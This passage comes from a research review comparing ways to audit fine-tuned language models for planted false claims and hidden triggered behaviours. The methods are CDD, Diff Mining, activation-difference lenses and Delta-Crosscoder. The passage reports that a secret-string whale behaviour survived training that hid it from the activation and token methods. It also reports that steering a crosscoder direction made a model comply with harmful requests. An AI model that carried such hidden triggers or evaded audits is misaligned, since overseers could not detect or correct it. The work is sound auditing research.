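The cut-off also rules out "cake" in the illustrative example. Its probability is one in ten thousand, so it could pass only if the most likely token had a probability of one in a thousand or less. CDD therefore depends on openings that already make the planted subject fairly likely, whereas Diff Mining can detect the subject in the middle of an unrelated text.

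The researchers sampled ten texts from each opening, and a language model summarized all 50 in one description. They tested 20 models, made by training four chat models on each of five subjects: cakes, the ALS drug Relyvrio, the "ignore below" comment, a Kansas vote on abortion, and Roman concrete. A grader scored each description three times, from 1 to 5. A description had to include two specific planted facts, such as names or numbers, to score 4, and five such facts to score 5.

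CDD averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 models. On the same test, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) averaged 2.42. ADL is the method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that interprets average activation differences and steers with them. The CDD paper reports that CDD did better than ADL on 19 models, but its scores show 18, with a tie on one of the Roman concrete models. Both methods failed on the cake version of Qwen 32B.

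For a small Gemma model trained on the Relyvrio documents, CDD recovered the false 12–0 committee vote and the 37% reduction in decline. ADL indicated only that the training was medical. For a small Qwen model, CDD recovered 450°F, the frozen butter and the quarter cup of vanilla. The same description also listed a quarter cup each of vinegar and olive oil, which were not planted, and an auditor could not have told these amounts from the planted ones.

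CDD was also much faster than ADL. On models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, CDD took 17 seconds on average, compared with 2,906 for ADL, which tries about ten steering strengths and uses a language model to judge the results. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, CDD took 91 seconds and ADL took 3,787.

### How much comes from the base model

With β = 0, the formula no longer includes the base model, so CDD is just a way of prompting the fine-tuned model. Brzozowski and colleagues tested this version and other values of β and c on two of the four chat models. The table gives scores averaged over the five subjects.

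| Model | Cut-off c | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 0 (none) | 2.84 | 3.60 | 3.02 |
| Gemma 1B | 0.1 | 3.71 | 4.31 | 4.44 |
| Qwen 32B | 0 (none) | 3.13 | 3.96 | 4.36 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.49 | 4.11 |

At the standard cut-off, Gemma scores 3.71 with prompting alone, and subtracting the base model adds 0.60. Qwen scores 1.82 with prompting alone, and the subtraction adds 1.67. The researchers conclude that in large models, the base model's broad knowledge hides the effect of fine-tuning until amplification reveals it.

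Removing the cut-off raises Qwen's score for prompting alone from 1.82 to 3.13, and subtraction at β = 1 then adds 0.83. Much of the apparent need for a base model therefore came from the cut-off, which removed the planted subject's tokens. Subtraction still raises both models' scores by roughly one point on a five-point scale at good settings.

An auditor without the base model can still use the prompting. For the same two chat models, ADL averaged about 2.4 on Gemma and 2.1 on Qwen. Prompting using only the fine-tuned model scored higher than ADL at every cut-off tested on Gemma and at the two lowest on Qwen. The experiment doesn't show whether the missing template or the near-empty openings mattered more, because it varied neither.

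### Was the comparison with activations fair?

The comparison was fair in that both methods used the same models, summarizing model and grader. If anything, the tuning favored ADL, because its steering strength was adjusted for each model, while CDD used one setting throughout.

The grading favored CDD. Brzozowski and colleagues wrote a new rubric that counts only specific names, numbers and mechanisms, while the rubric used in earlier work on these test models also gives credit for planted facts described in general terms. A description that mentions unusual oven temperatures and cold butter could score well on the older rubric but would score 2 on the new one. The stricter rubric is reasonable for an auditor who wants the exact claim, but it favors a method that reproduces whole documents over one that returns tokens and steered chat replies.

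The results also depend on the summarizing model. The original ADL experiments used GPT-5, which could also question both models, while the head-to-head comparison used a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-122B. When the CDD researchers switched to another open model, GPT OSS 120B, CDD's count rose from 16 of 20 models to all 20. They report no similar rerun for ADL, so switching models might have raised its score too.

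The prompting differs even more. CDD has the fine-tuned model continue a nearly blank document, a format close to that of its training data. ADL steers the model while it answers ordinary chat requests, such as one for a joke about a barista. Since prompting alone did better than ADL on both models in the ablation, the result is weak evidence about whether token probabilities contain more information than activations. A fairer test would use the activation difference to steer the model as it continues the same nearly blank documents, without a chat template.

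CDD's way of prompting may also suit these test models unusually well. The researchers tried it on small Llama models trained on reasoning problems, and it recovered the subject and often the exact wording of the questions. But those models were trained to produce the questions as well as the answers. Chat models are usually trained only on the assistant's replies, so they have had much less training in producing the rest of their training data without a prompt.

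## Comparing the activations of the two models

A model computes token scores in the last step of its computation. An auditor who has the weights of both models can also compare the models' activations at earlier layers. These activations carry information that later layers have not yet turned into scores.

### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) in October 2025. The method relies on the fact that many test models have slightly different activations from their base models even on unrelated text, and the difference is related to what they were fine-tuned on. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about cakes shows a cake-related difference even on a web page about tax law.

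1. **Run both models on unrelated text.** The researchers used 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They needed only the first five tokens of each, because an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it.
2. **Subtract.** At the middle layer, for text x and token position j, the activation difference is

   δ(x, j) = h_ft(x, j) − h_base(x, j)

3. **Average over the texts.** This gives one vector for each of the five positions:

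   δ̄(j) = (1/10,000) Σ δ(x, j), summing over all texts x

4. **Read the vectors as words**, using two existing tools called the logit lens and Patchscope.
5. **Steer with them.** The researchers added αδ̄(j) to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answered 20 ordinary chat requests.

The averaging in step 3 matters most. Suppose each difference consists of a constant shift, the same for every text, plus a part that varies randomly from text to text. Averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks the random part about a hundredfold and leaves the constant shift. The method therefore finds changes that are present in nearly all texts, and largely averages away changes that occur only in a few contexts.

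The choice of five tokens is not critical. The researchers tried positions up to 128 and found that later ones generally carried less information, although the best position varied by model.

### Reading a vector as words

The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were the final activation:

P = softmax(W_U · norm(δ̄))

Here norm is the model's final normalization and W_U is the matrix that turns the last activation into logits.

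This skips half the network. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that a middle layer may represent a concept along one direction and the final layer along another, because the layers in between rotate and mix what they receive. A newer tool, the J-lens, corrects for this with a matrix J for each layer, which describes how a small change at that layer shifts the final activation, on average over ordinary text. The lens reads Jδ̄ instead of δ̄. Fitting J takes extra computation, but only once per base model.

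Petrowitsch and colleagues tried both lenses on a small Qwen model trained to bring up whales whenever a secret string appeared in the prompt. On ordinary text without the string, ADL ranked the best whale-related word 131st out of 72,558 with the logit lens, 22nd with the J-lens, and 2nd with a refined version of the J-lens. But the newer lenses did not help on every model.

Patchscope uses the fine-tuned model itself to translate δ̄ into words. The researchers give the model a prompt that repeats words and numbers, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. They replace the question mark's activation at the middle layer with λδ̄, where λ sets the strength. The model then continues the pattern by predicting a word for what the inserted vector represents. If the vector represents cooking, "culinary" becomes a likely next token.

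The words in the prompt can contaminate the answer, so the researchers ran three prompts with different words and kept only tokens that ranked in the top 16,384 for all three. They also tried 30 values of λ and had a language model choose the one that gave the largest set of related words. Choosing λ this way makes the output easier to read but also favors readings that look meaningful.

A comparison with unsubtracted activations suggests that the readings are more than an artefact of that selection. Depending on the test model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the best position were relevant to the training data. Far fewer were relevant when the researchers read the average activations of either model alone. The subtraction therefore helps reveal the training data, and its benefit is clearer here than in the CDD experiments, where prompting alone accounted for much of the score.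 In one Gemma model, however, which the researchers had fine-tuned in full rather than with LoRA, the trace was strong enough to read without the base model.

The best layer depends on the use. Token readings improved with depth up to the last layer, where the logit lens output is close to the logit differences that Diff Mining counts. Steering worked best from the middle layer.

### What the cake model yields

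For the small Gemma model trained on the cake documents, Patchscope's top token was "Culinary", at 52%, followed by a Korean word for "you", at 40%. The next tokens were "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science", each under 3%.

Steering revealed more about the training data. When the researchers asked for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". From this and similar evidence, an investigating agent concluded that the training data was technical cooking instruction, with professional dessert recipes and an emphasis on thermal techniques.

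That description scored 3 out of 5. It gets the topic and register of the documents right, but an auditor would not know from it that the model had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F.

The same joke request worked better on a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Patchscope gave "stocks", "investments" and "high", and the steered model responded with a pitch for tripling one's risk. The agent's description scored 5. The agent had to find a subject and a tendency, which a constant shift can convey more easily than a specific number.

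### The agent experiment

The researchers tested the method at scale on 33 models built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false claims from synthetic documents. Six had learned harmful advice in one field, such as medicine or finance, and six had learned to play the guessing game with a secret word. The last was the model that prefers cats.

The agent, GPT-5, received the top 20 tokens from both lenses at all five positions, along with a steered and an unsteered reply to each of the 20 requests. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second language model graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad objective of the training.

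| The agent had | Queries | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The zero-query result is the most informative. An agent that only read the ADL results, without querying either model, identified the broad objective about twice as often as an agent with 50 queries and no ADL results. The guessing-game models, which readily reveal the game in conversation, raised the second agent's overall success rate to 39%, so its rate on the other models was lower.

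The 1% figure for high scores presumably counts individual runs, since one model out of 33 would be 3%. The paper's statement that ADL is over 30 times better at finding details depends on very few successes. A description can also score 4 without stating any fact exactly. The cake model has seven key facts, and the rubric gives a 4 for stating one exactly or about a quarter of them in general terms, so a description that mentioned a very hot oven and very cold butter would probably qualify.

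The percentages also depend on the agent. In a single run with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model, the agent with ADL and five queries scored at least 2 on 97% of the models and at least 4 on 60%. Without ADL but with 50 queries, the figures were 12% and 6%. The weaker agent scored at least 4 twice as often as the stronger one, which is odd and a reason to treat the percentages as rough. Both agents scored much higher with ADL than without it.

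Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) later found a similar gap when they reran ADL on three Qwen models trained on harmful advice, in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. An agent with ADL and no queries averaged 3.55, while an agent with five queries and no ADL averaged 1.80. They also tried two methods that describe an activation difference in sentences. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, averaged 3.18. Natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe an activation well enough for a second network to reconstruct it, averaged 2.67. The autoencoders' descriptions tended to open with the format of the text, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject only in passing.

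ADL is not the best method on every test. CDD recovered more specific facts than ADL from models with planted claims (see the previous section), although the grading and the prompts favored CDD.

### When the exact base model is missing

An auditor may have the original pretrained model but not the chat model as it was before fine-tuning on the planted documents. Subtracting the pretrained model's activations from the fine-tuned model's then gives the combined effect of the chat training and the planted documents.

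The ADL researchers tested this with five planted claims in each of two models. The relevant tokens were less prominent, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly from its grades with the proper base model. About 20 million tokens of documents on one subject had a clearer effect on the average activations than all of chat training.

This helps an auditor, but the test models may be unrealistic. When the researchers compared pretrained networks with ordinary chat models, they found little or no readable trace of the chat training. They suspect that training on a single narrow subject makes the traces artificially strong, a possibility the next section examines.

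The two models also differ more on text related to the fine-tuning than on unrelated text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that fine-tuning had moved the activations of 80 guessing-game models roughly three to five times as far on prompts about the game as on neutral prompts. ADL uses neutral text because the auditor doesn't yet know the subject. An auditor who suspected a particular subject could run the same subtraction on text about it, and might see changes too weak or too local to show up elsewhere.

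### Crosscoders

ADL produces one average vector per position. If fine-tuning taught the model two unrelated things, that vector contains both, and steering with it pushes the model towards both. Crosscoders are meant to separate such things.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models together. It learns a dictionary of thousands of features, and each entry has two directions, one in the base model's activations and one in the fine-tuned model's. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, describe the standard design. For a pair of activations x_base and x_ft, the crosscoder computes

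u = ½(E_base · x_base + E_ft · x_ft)
z = u with all but its largest entries set to zero

and then reconstructs both activations from the same short list of active entries:

x̂_base = D_base · z
x̂_ft = D_ft · z

Training adjusts the matrices E and D to make the two reconstructions as accurate as possible. The columns of D_base and D_ft are the directions.

To judge whether entry i is specific to one model, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

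R(i) = ‖d_ft(i)‖ / (‖d_ft(i)‖ + ‖d_base(i)‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the entry about equally. A value near 1 means that it matters only for reconstructing the fine-tuned model, and a value near 0 that it matters only for the base model. (Kassem and colleagues print the ratio with the base model's length on top, but they treat high values as specific to fine-tuning, so they seem to have used the version given here.)

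This design has difficulty with narrow fine-tuning. The crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with only a limited number of entries active at once. Almost everything in the two models' activations is shared, such as grammar, punctuation and common topics. An entry for a planted claim about cakes would reduce the total error very little, so training tends to use the available entries for something more common. The crosscoder therefore misses the change an auditor cares about, even if that change has a large effect on what the model writes.

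### Delta-Crosscoder

Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem and colleagues published in March 2026, adds a reward for explaining the difference itself. The researchers set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared concepts and reserve the other 80% for what differs. With Δ = x_ft − x_base, and z_Δ for the active entries in the reserved part, the added loss is

L_Δ = ‖Δ − (D_ft − D_base) · z_Δ‖²

This term leaves out the shared entries, so they can't absorb the difference. The full loss is the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms plus 0.005 · L_Δ. Weighting L_Δ more heavily made the reconstructions worse.

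The researchers also chose the training text to bring out the difference between the models. They had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the resulting text. If fine-tuning changed how the model answers, some of this text will reflect the change.

They tested the method on ten models. Six gave harmful advice, two held planted claims (the cakes and the Kansas vote), one played the guessing game with the word "gold", and one preferred cats. For each, they took the three reserved entries with the highest R and checked them in three ways:

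- They steered the fine-tuned model with the entry's direction, forwards and backwards, on unrelated prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
- They steered the base model in the same way.
- They read the texts on which the entry was most active.

In the cake model, one entry accounted for most of the effect. Steering forwards made the model bring up oven temperatures and cooling unprompted. The most typical tokens in the entry's top texts included "cake", "butter", "freezing" and "450". This is closer to the exact claim than the ADL reading of the Gemma model. However, "450" may have come straight from the planted documents, because Kassem and colleagues by default include the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text. An auditor normally wouldn't have that data. They found much the same entries when they repeated the training without it for the Kansas claim and for harmful advice,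 but they don't report this check for the cakes.

The separation into entries was most useful for the models that gave harmful advice. One entry controlled the bad advice and another controlled refusals. Steering the refusal entry one way made the model refuse harmless requests, and steering it the other way made it comply with harmful ones. An auditor who saw only an average difference could easily have missed that fine-tuning had also affected refusals. The "gold" model also had two main entries, one for caution and one for speaking in riddles. Neither made the model say the secret word, but "gold" appeared in the riddle entry's top texts.

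### Is the extra machinery worth it?

The new loss seems to improve crosscoders. With it, Kassem and colleagues found an entry that passed their checks for each of the ten models. An earlier design that also reserves shared entries succeeded on six. They report four successes for a standard crosscoder, although they list five models. They knew what each model had learned when they judged the entries, which makes success easier to recognize than it would be in an audit.

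They also tested for false alarms by training a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of a Llama model. All values of R fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no entry passed the checks. This is an easy test, since identical models have no activation difference. A harder test would use a model fine-tuned on something harmless. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such controls for their own comparison, on the same prompts as the model under test but with normal answers.

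R may not be much higher in real cases. For one fine-tuned model, Kassem and colleagues give the most extreme value as "52.5", which presumably means 52.5%, or 0.525. If so, even the entries they call specific to fine-tuning are almost as strong in the base model.

Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as ADL overall. GPT-5.2 graded what each Delta-Crosscoder entry revealed, and the researchers compared these grades with the best ones reported for ADL on each type of model. The two methods were comparable on planted claims and harmful advice, both got full marks on the guessing game, and ADL did better on the preference for cats. Different graders scored the two methods using different evidence, so small gaps between the grades mean little.

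Kassem and colleagues argue that Delta-Crosscoder is more efficient than ADL because ADL relies on an agent that questions the model repeatedly. But ADL identified the broad objective for 82% of its models without any questions. ADL computes its averages from about 50,000 tokens of text per model, while Delta-Crosscoder trains on about 200 million for every pair of models. Steering requires further computation, but both methods use it. It makes sense to start with ADL and train a crosscoder only if ADL's result looks like a mixture of several things.

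### From a direction to a belief

Both methods usually reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, and steering often also reproduces the format of the training data. Sometimes the results include a specific claim, but they do not establish that the model believes it.

If a model agrees with a planted claim when steered, that does not show that it believes the claim. Kassem and colleagues asked the base model whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, and it correctly disagreed. When they steered it with the cake entry's direction, it agreed. The base model had never seen the planted documents, so it could not have been revealing a belief learned from them. Steering could have the same effect on a fine-tuned model that had learned to write about hot ovens without accepting the advice. Asking the steered model about a different false temperature, such as 600°F, would at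 least show whether the direction favors the planted number or just agreement.

These methods also do not show when a model would use what it has learned. Steering applies the direction at every token, regardless of the prompt, so it bypasses the conditions under which the model would normally act. The whale model mentioned whales in 94% of its replies when the secret string was present and in none when it was absent. ADL could reveal the whale topic, but an auditor could not learn about the string from an average over ordinary web text.

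It could detect whales only because the training had also left a faint trace on text without the string. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained further versions in which that trace was penalized. The hidden behaviour survived, but ADL and Diff Mining mostly failed to detect it, while a comparison of the two models' weights still did. Other changes to the models made the weight comparison fail, but not ADL. Finding nothing in the activations on ordinary text therefore rules out a constant shift, but not a belief or behaviour that appears only in particular contexts.

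## Whether the traces come from the belief or from how the test model was trained

A model trained on a single subject may carry that subject into every text, whether or not it believes the planted claim. Developers usually fine-tune on more varied data, which does not push a model to favor one subject everywhere. The detection rates in the previous two sections may therefore depend on how researchers made the test models, and may not generalize well to ordinary fine-tuned models.

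*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* raises this objection to its own results and tests it.

### Overfitting to one subject

The suspected cause is a form of overfitting, in which a model gets better on its training data at the expense of other text. All 40,000 synthetic documents share a subject, so a constant shift towards that subject lowers the loss on all of them, and the training data includes no text on which the shift would raise the loss. If this explanation is right, removing the shift should raise the loss on the synthetic documents and lower it on ordinary text.

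The ADL researchers ran the base and fine-tuned models side by side on the same text. At every token, in the middle layer, they replaced one component of the fine-tuned activation with the base model's:

h̃ = P · h_base + (I − P) · h_ft, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

Here δ̄ is the average activation difference. P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps everything else. If the base model's activation measures 2 along δ̄ and the fine-tuned model's measures 5, the edit changes the 5 to 2 and leaves the rest of the fine-tuned activation unchanged. The researchers then recorded how much the edit changed the loss.

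Overwriting any part of an activation might do some damage, so the researchers also tested other directions for comparison. To get each one, they took the base model's activations at two random tokens of chat text and subtracted one from the other. They didn't use random directions because many of those hardly affect what a model computes, which would make them a weak control. They repeated this process 64 times and averaged the effects.

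They tested three planted claims in each of three small models. On the synthetic documents, the edit raised the loss in all three models much more than the comparison directions did. On web text, it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, as the overfitting explanation predicts.

In the Gemma model, the loss on web text rose slightly, about as much as it did for the comparison directions. Fine-tuning had moved this model's activations far from the base model's, so inserting base-model values along almost any direction disrupted it. That disruption could hide a benefit from removing the shift, so this result is weak evidence either way.

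LoRA does not explain the shift, since full fine-tuning of the same three models left slightly stronger traces. But the replacement test measures how well a model predicts text, not what it believes, so a model could lose the shift and still give 450°F as the right temperature.

### Diluting the training data

The mixing experiments come closer to separating the trace from the belief. The researchers mixed the 40,000 synthetic documents with 4,000 to 80,000 ordinary web documents, in ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. They scored the planted belief by averaging three tests: a two-option multiple-choice question, an open-ended question, and a comparison of the true and false descriptions.

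Even 4,000 web documents weakened the traces considerably. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the traces kept fading as the share of web text grew, while the belief weakened only a little. Some relevant tokens remained in Qwen even at a ratio of 1:2. In the Llama model, the traces fell to the level of the unsubtracted activations at 1:0.1, but the belief weakened noticeably too.

At a 1:1 ratio, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5 in any setting, so the agents found the rough subject at best. The standard recipe of Slocum and colleagues also uses 1:1, so ADL would probably do badly on test models made that way.

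The Qwen and Gemma results suggest that a model can hold a planted belief without much of the constant shift that ADL detects. The Llama result is harder to interpret because that model barely holds the belief, so ADL's failure to detect it doesn't show a weakness in the method.

The researchers also repeated the replacement test on the 1:2 models. Removing the shift raised the loss on the synthetic documents by about half as much as before. These models had trained for three times as many steps and had probably moved further from the base model, which should have made the replacement more disruptive. The shift may therefore have weakened by more than half.

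Other remedies were less useful. Training on fewer synthetic documents weakened both the trace and the belief. The researchers also removed the five average-difference directions from the middle layer throughout training, so that the model could not use them there. This shrank the traces only modestly, perhaps because the model learned much the same shift in other directions or layers.

Mixing unrelated conversations into the training data of models that give harmful advice weakened the traces but did not hide them completely. An agent with ADL still did better than one that had 50 queries and no ADL. The models also kept giving misaligned answers, at most slightly less often than without the added conversations.

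### Diff Mining on diluted models

Kocher and colleagues compared ADL with Diff Mining at ratios from 1:0 to 1:2. Diff Mining counts the tokens whose scores rise most. It found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio, and agents given its token list described the training more accurately.

Diff Mining may work better than ADL under dilution because it can detect a subject that appears at only some positions, while ADL can detect only a subject that is still present after averaging over thousands of texts.

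However, the comparison covered only the planted cake claim in the small Qwen model. ADL's relevant tokens never completely disappeared in Qwen, so it may be an easier case than Llama. The comparison also used ADL's logit lens readings, which contain fewer relevant tokens than its Patchscope readings. The result shows that a subject can still be detected after dilution, but not how well Diff Mining would do on other diluted models.

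The added web text can leave a trace of its own. As its share grew, Diff Mining often returned pornographic and vulgar words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that web text contains such words and that more training on web text partly undoes the chat training that had suppressed them. An auditor who didn't know about the web text could easily misjudge what the developer wanted the model to learn.

### Broader and more ordinary fine-tuning

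Ordinary chat training leaves little or no readable trace in the activation differences. The ADL researchers compared three pretrained models with their chat versions and found one exception, a set of seven Chinese tokens at a single position in the Qwen model, with meanings such as "on the basis of". These might be common phrases in Qwen's chat data, but the researchers could not check because they had no access to it. Without that data, they also had to judge relevance against a generic description of chat training, so they may have overlooked some traces.

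They also tested three versions of a Qwen vision-language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on questions about biomedical images, food and satellite images. The examples in these datasets resemble one another less than the synthetic documents do, and the traces were almost absent. Even so, an agent that saw only the ADL results described the training better than an agent that could make 50 queries but had no ADL results.

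The ADL agent did worse when it could ask five questions. It often started with the right idea, then got sidetracked by describing an image in words and asking both models to describe it back. Both gave similar descriptions. The researchers found by hand that it worked better to ask "Tell me about this image" with no image attached. The base model usually refused, while the fine-tuned model often described an image from the domain it was fine-tuned on.

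Token-probability methods have had some success on models without planted claims. Brzozowski and colleagues fine-tuned ten small Llama models on four public datasets of causal and temporal reasoning problems. They used the datasets separately and combined, with and without worked reasoning in the answers. They then applied Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), which amplifies the difference in token scores while the model continues a nearly blank document.

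| Training data | CDD | ADL |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset, no worked reasoning | 5 on all four models | 1 to 2 |
| One dataset, worked reasoning | 3 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| All four datasets, no worked reasoning | 4 | 1 |
| All four datasets, worked reasoning | 5 | 2 |

CDD identified all four datasets in the combined models. It was less reliable at telling whether the answers contained worked reasoning, and was correct for only two of the five pairs of models. These datasets are more realistic than documents about invented facts but still narrow, because each presents its problems in a fixed format. CDD reproduces formats well. ADL may have failed because the problems share a format but no single subject.

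Kocher and colleagues tried Diff Mining on a publicly released 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek's R1 model. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay", which fit the style of those transcripts. This is a more ordinary fine-tune than any of the planted-claim models. But the tokens reflect how the model reasons, and there was no known hidden fact to look for, so the test can't show what Diff Mining missed.

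### Dr. Elena Rodriguez

Brzozowski and colleagues noticed that the same fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, kept appearing in CDD's output, although she was not part of any of the planted claims. In texts about baking, she was a cake researcher. Elsewhere she chaired a drug advisory committee, wrote code-review guidelines as a chief technology officer, analyzed the Kansas abortion vote, and studied the chemistry of Roman concrete.

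The researchers searched the synthetic training documents for her name and compared the results with 200 CDD texts on each subject.

| Subject | Training documents that name her | CDD texts that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Relyvrio | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| "Ignore below" comment | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cakes | 0.5% | 49.0% |

The Claude model that wrote the documents had apparently used her name whenever a document called for an expert (Apollo Research's "Sarah Chen" is a similar case). Fine-tuning stored the name along with the planted claims, and CDD recovered both. The name appears less often in the concrete texts, where it competes with Dr. Marina Castelletti, an invented scientist who belongs to the planted claim. Castelletti appears in 98.9% of the concrete documents and in none of the others, which suggests that the search worked.

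The cake figures don't fit this account. Elena Rodriguez appears in about half of the CDD texts but almost none of the documents. The documents were written and then rewritten, and the researchers suspect that a different model version added her during rewriting. If so, the models might have trained on text that differs from the documents the researchers searched. The released files are not enough to settle the question. For now, how often a detail appears in CDD's output is an unreliable guide to how often it appears in the training data.

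The output contained other leftovers. The figure 47% appeared in texts about Relyvrio, code comments and Roman concrete, although it was not a planted fact for any of them. An auditor who read only the Relyvrio texts would find a 12–0 vote, a 37% reduction in decline, the figure 47% and Dr. Rodriguez. The first two were planted and the last two were accidental, but nothing in the texts distinguishes them. The model that summarized these texts even described Dr. Rodriguez as the central researcher.

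Diff Mining found similar leftovers in the model trained on both cakes and code comments. The code topic it extracted gave high weights to "guard" and "Track". According to Kocher and colleagues, the synthetic documents often mention fictitious names such as "CodeGuard", and many include tracking numbers. From those two words, an auditor might reasonably have guessed that the fine-tuning concerned security or surveillance.

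These traces are evidence about the training data, and are sometimes useful. In 6 of the 20 descriptions that Brzozowski and colleagues collected, the summarizing model inferred that the documents were synthetic or invented, partly because one person had expertise in so many unrelated fields. The person's name might also help identify the model that wrote the documents, since different Claude versions tend to produce different names. But the name is weak evidence that the training documents were synthetic, because a model could also pick up such names from the web. The researchers found invented experts of this kind listed as authors on 1,655 records in Zenodo, a public research archive.

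### Checks for people who build or use test models

Several models trained on documents from the same pipeline, each with a different planted claim, make a useful control. If a name, number or heading style turns up in all of them, it probably comes from the pipeline. The researchers could easily recognize the name Elena Rodriguez as an accident because they had five unrelated subjects to compare. Measuring false alarms still requires a model fine-tuned on harmless data.

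Researchers should also test detection methods on models whose training data was diluted with unrelated text. The ADL researchers recommend mixing in as much of it as possible while checking that the model still holds the planted belief. Reporting both the detection score and the strength of the belief at each mixing ratio would let readers tell whether a method missed a belief or the model never acquired it.

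Neither check separates the subject of a claim from the claim itself. Researchers could separate them by training a comparison model on true facts, using the same document generator, document types, amount of web text and training settings. For the cake claim, the comparison documents would recommend 350°F and softened butter. Both models would probably show traces of cooking, professional instruction and any recurring fictional experts. Subtracting the true-fact model's activations or token scores from the false-fact model's should cancel much of what they share and make the false claim easier to see.

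The cancellation would be imperfect, because the base model already encodes the fact that cakes bake at 350°F, so training on the true documents would change it less. An auditor would also need to suspect a particular claim before building the comparison. Since generating the documents takes few resources, the check could still be worthwhile once another method has identified a claim to test.

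## Testing whether the model believes the planted claim

An auditor with a candidate claim, such as "cakes bake at 450°F", can start by asking the model about it. If the model answers "450°F", it may believe the claim, but it may also have memorized a sentence or learned to answer as if a story were true. These possibilities lead to different behaviour on other tasks. For example, a model that had only memorized the sentence might still write oven software that heats to 350°F.

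### Three signs of belief

Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth, the degree to which a planted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. It has three parts:

- Generality: the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that involve it only indirectly.
- Robustness: the model keeps the claim when someone challenges it or tells it to check its own beliefs.
- Internal representation: the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements.

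The measure draws on philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it is a good way to predict its behaviour. On this view, a model can have beliefs whether or not it experiences anything. Generality and robustness fit this view closely because both concern behaviour. Internal representation is a further requirement, because a model could act on a claim in every context and still represent it as false.

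A model that has only memorized a sentence should fail the test of generality, and one that is pretending to believe the claim should fail the test of robustness. The test of internal representation is meant to detect a model that has learned to keep pretending under pressure.

### Questions that never mention the claim

The generality tests leave the claim out of the question. For the cake model, they include:

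1. **Downstream tasks.** The model writes code for a smart oven, or builds a web page with a sample recipe.
2. **Causal implications.** The model answers a question about a consequence of the claim, such as which temperature-related safety rules a commercial bakery needs.
3. **Fermi estimates.** The model makes a rough calculation several steps removed from the claim. For example, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

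Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each reply fitted the false claim or the true one. A keyword search could not have reliably told them apart. For example, one planted claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence because of an invented effect called Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring. Real traders do use Fibonacci ratios, and a model in which AlphaEdit had failed to implant the claim also put them in its trading software. Only the SDF model and a model with the claim in its system prompt cited the invented effect.

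SDF and prompting did well on all three tests, although both were weaker on egregious claims in the downstream tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. The SDF result is more impressive because coding tasks look nothing like the training documents. SDF models also gave answers consistent with the false claims as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although all the documents were in English. But a system prompt does about as well, so generality alone can't show that a model believes a claim.

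The scores also depend on how the judge treats vague replies. In the downstream tasks, it marked them as ambiguous and the researchers left them out. For causal implications, the researchers told the judge to count a reply that didn't mention the false claim as fitting the true one. Leaving out ambiguous replies can make a belief look stronger than it is. If 30 replies out of 100 use the false 450°F, 10 use the true 350°F and 60 are too vague to tell, the belief rate is 75% of the clear replies but 30% of all replies. Sutradhar and Roger divided by all replies, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those of Slocum and colleagues.

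### Arguing with the model

Slocum and colleagues tested robustness by pressuring the models in three ways. In the first test, a system prompt told the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In the second, the model had to identify what was false in a text that assumed the claim was true. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns.

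Models that had the claim only in a system prompt often gave it up. AlphaEdit models did poorly throughout. SDF models mostly kept claims from the after-cutoff, before-cutoff and subtle classes, but often gave up egregious ones.

One SDF model had learned the false claim that Kansas voters passed an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022 by 52% to 48%; 59% actually voted against it. After the warning about its training, the model still gave the planted result, while a prompted model correctly said that the amendment had failed. In the critique test, the SDF model raised a confused objection about a six-week abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed.

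The Kansas debate is less convincing. Claude mostly argued that a four-point margin was too narrow to change the law immediately. A model with a true belief about a close vote should also have resisted this poor argument.

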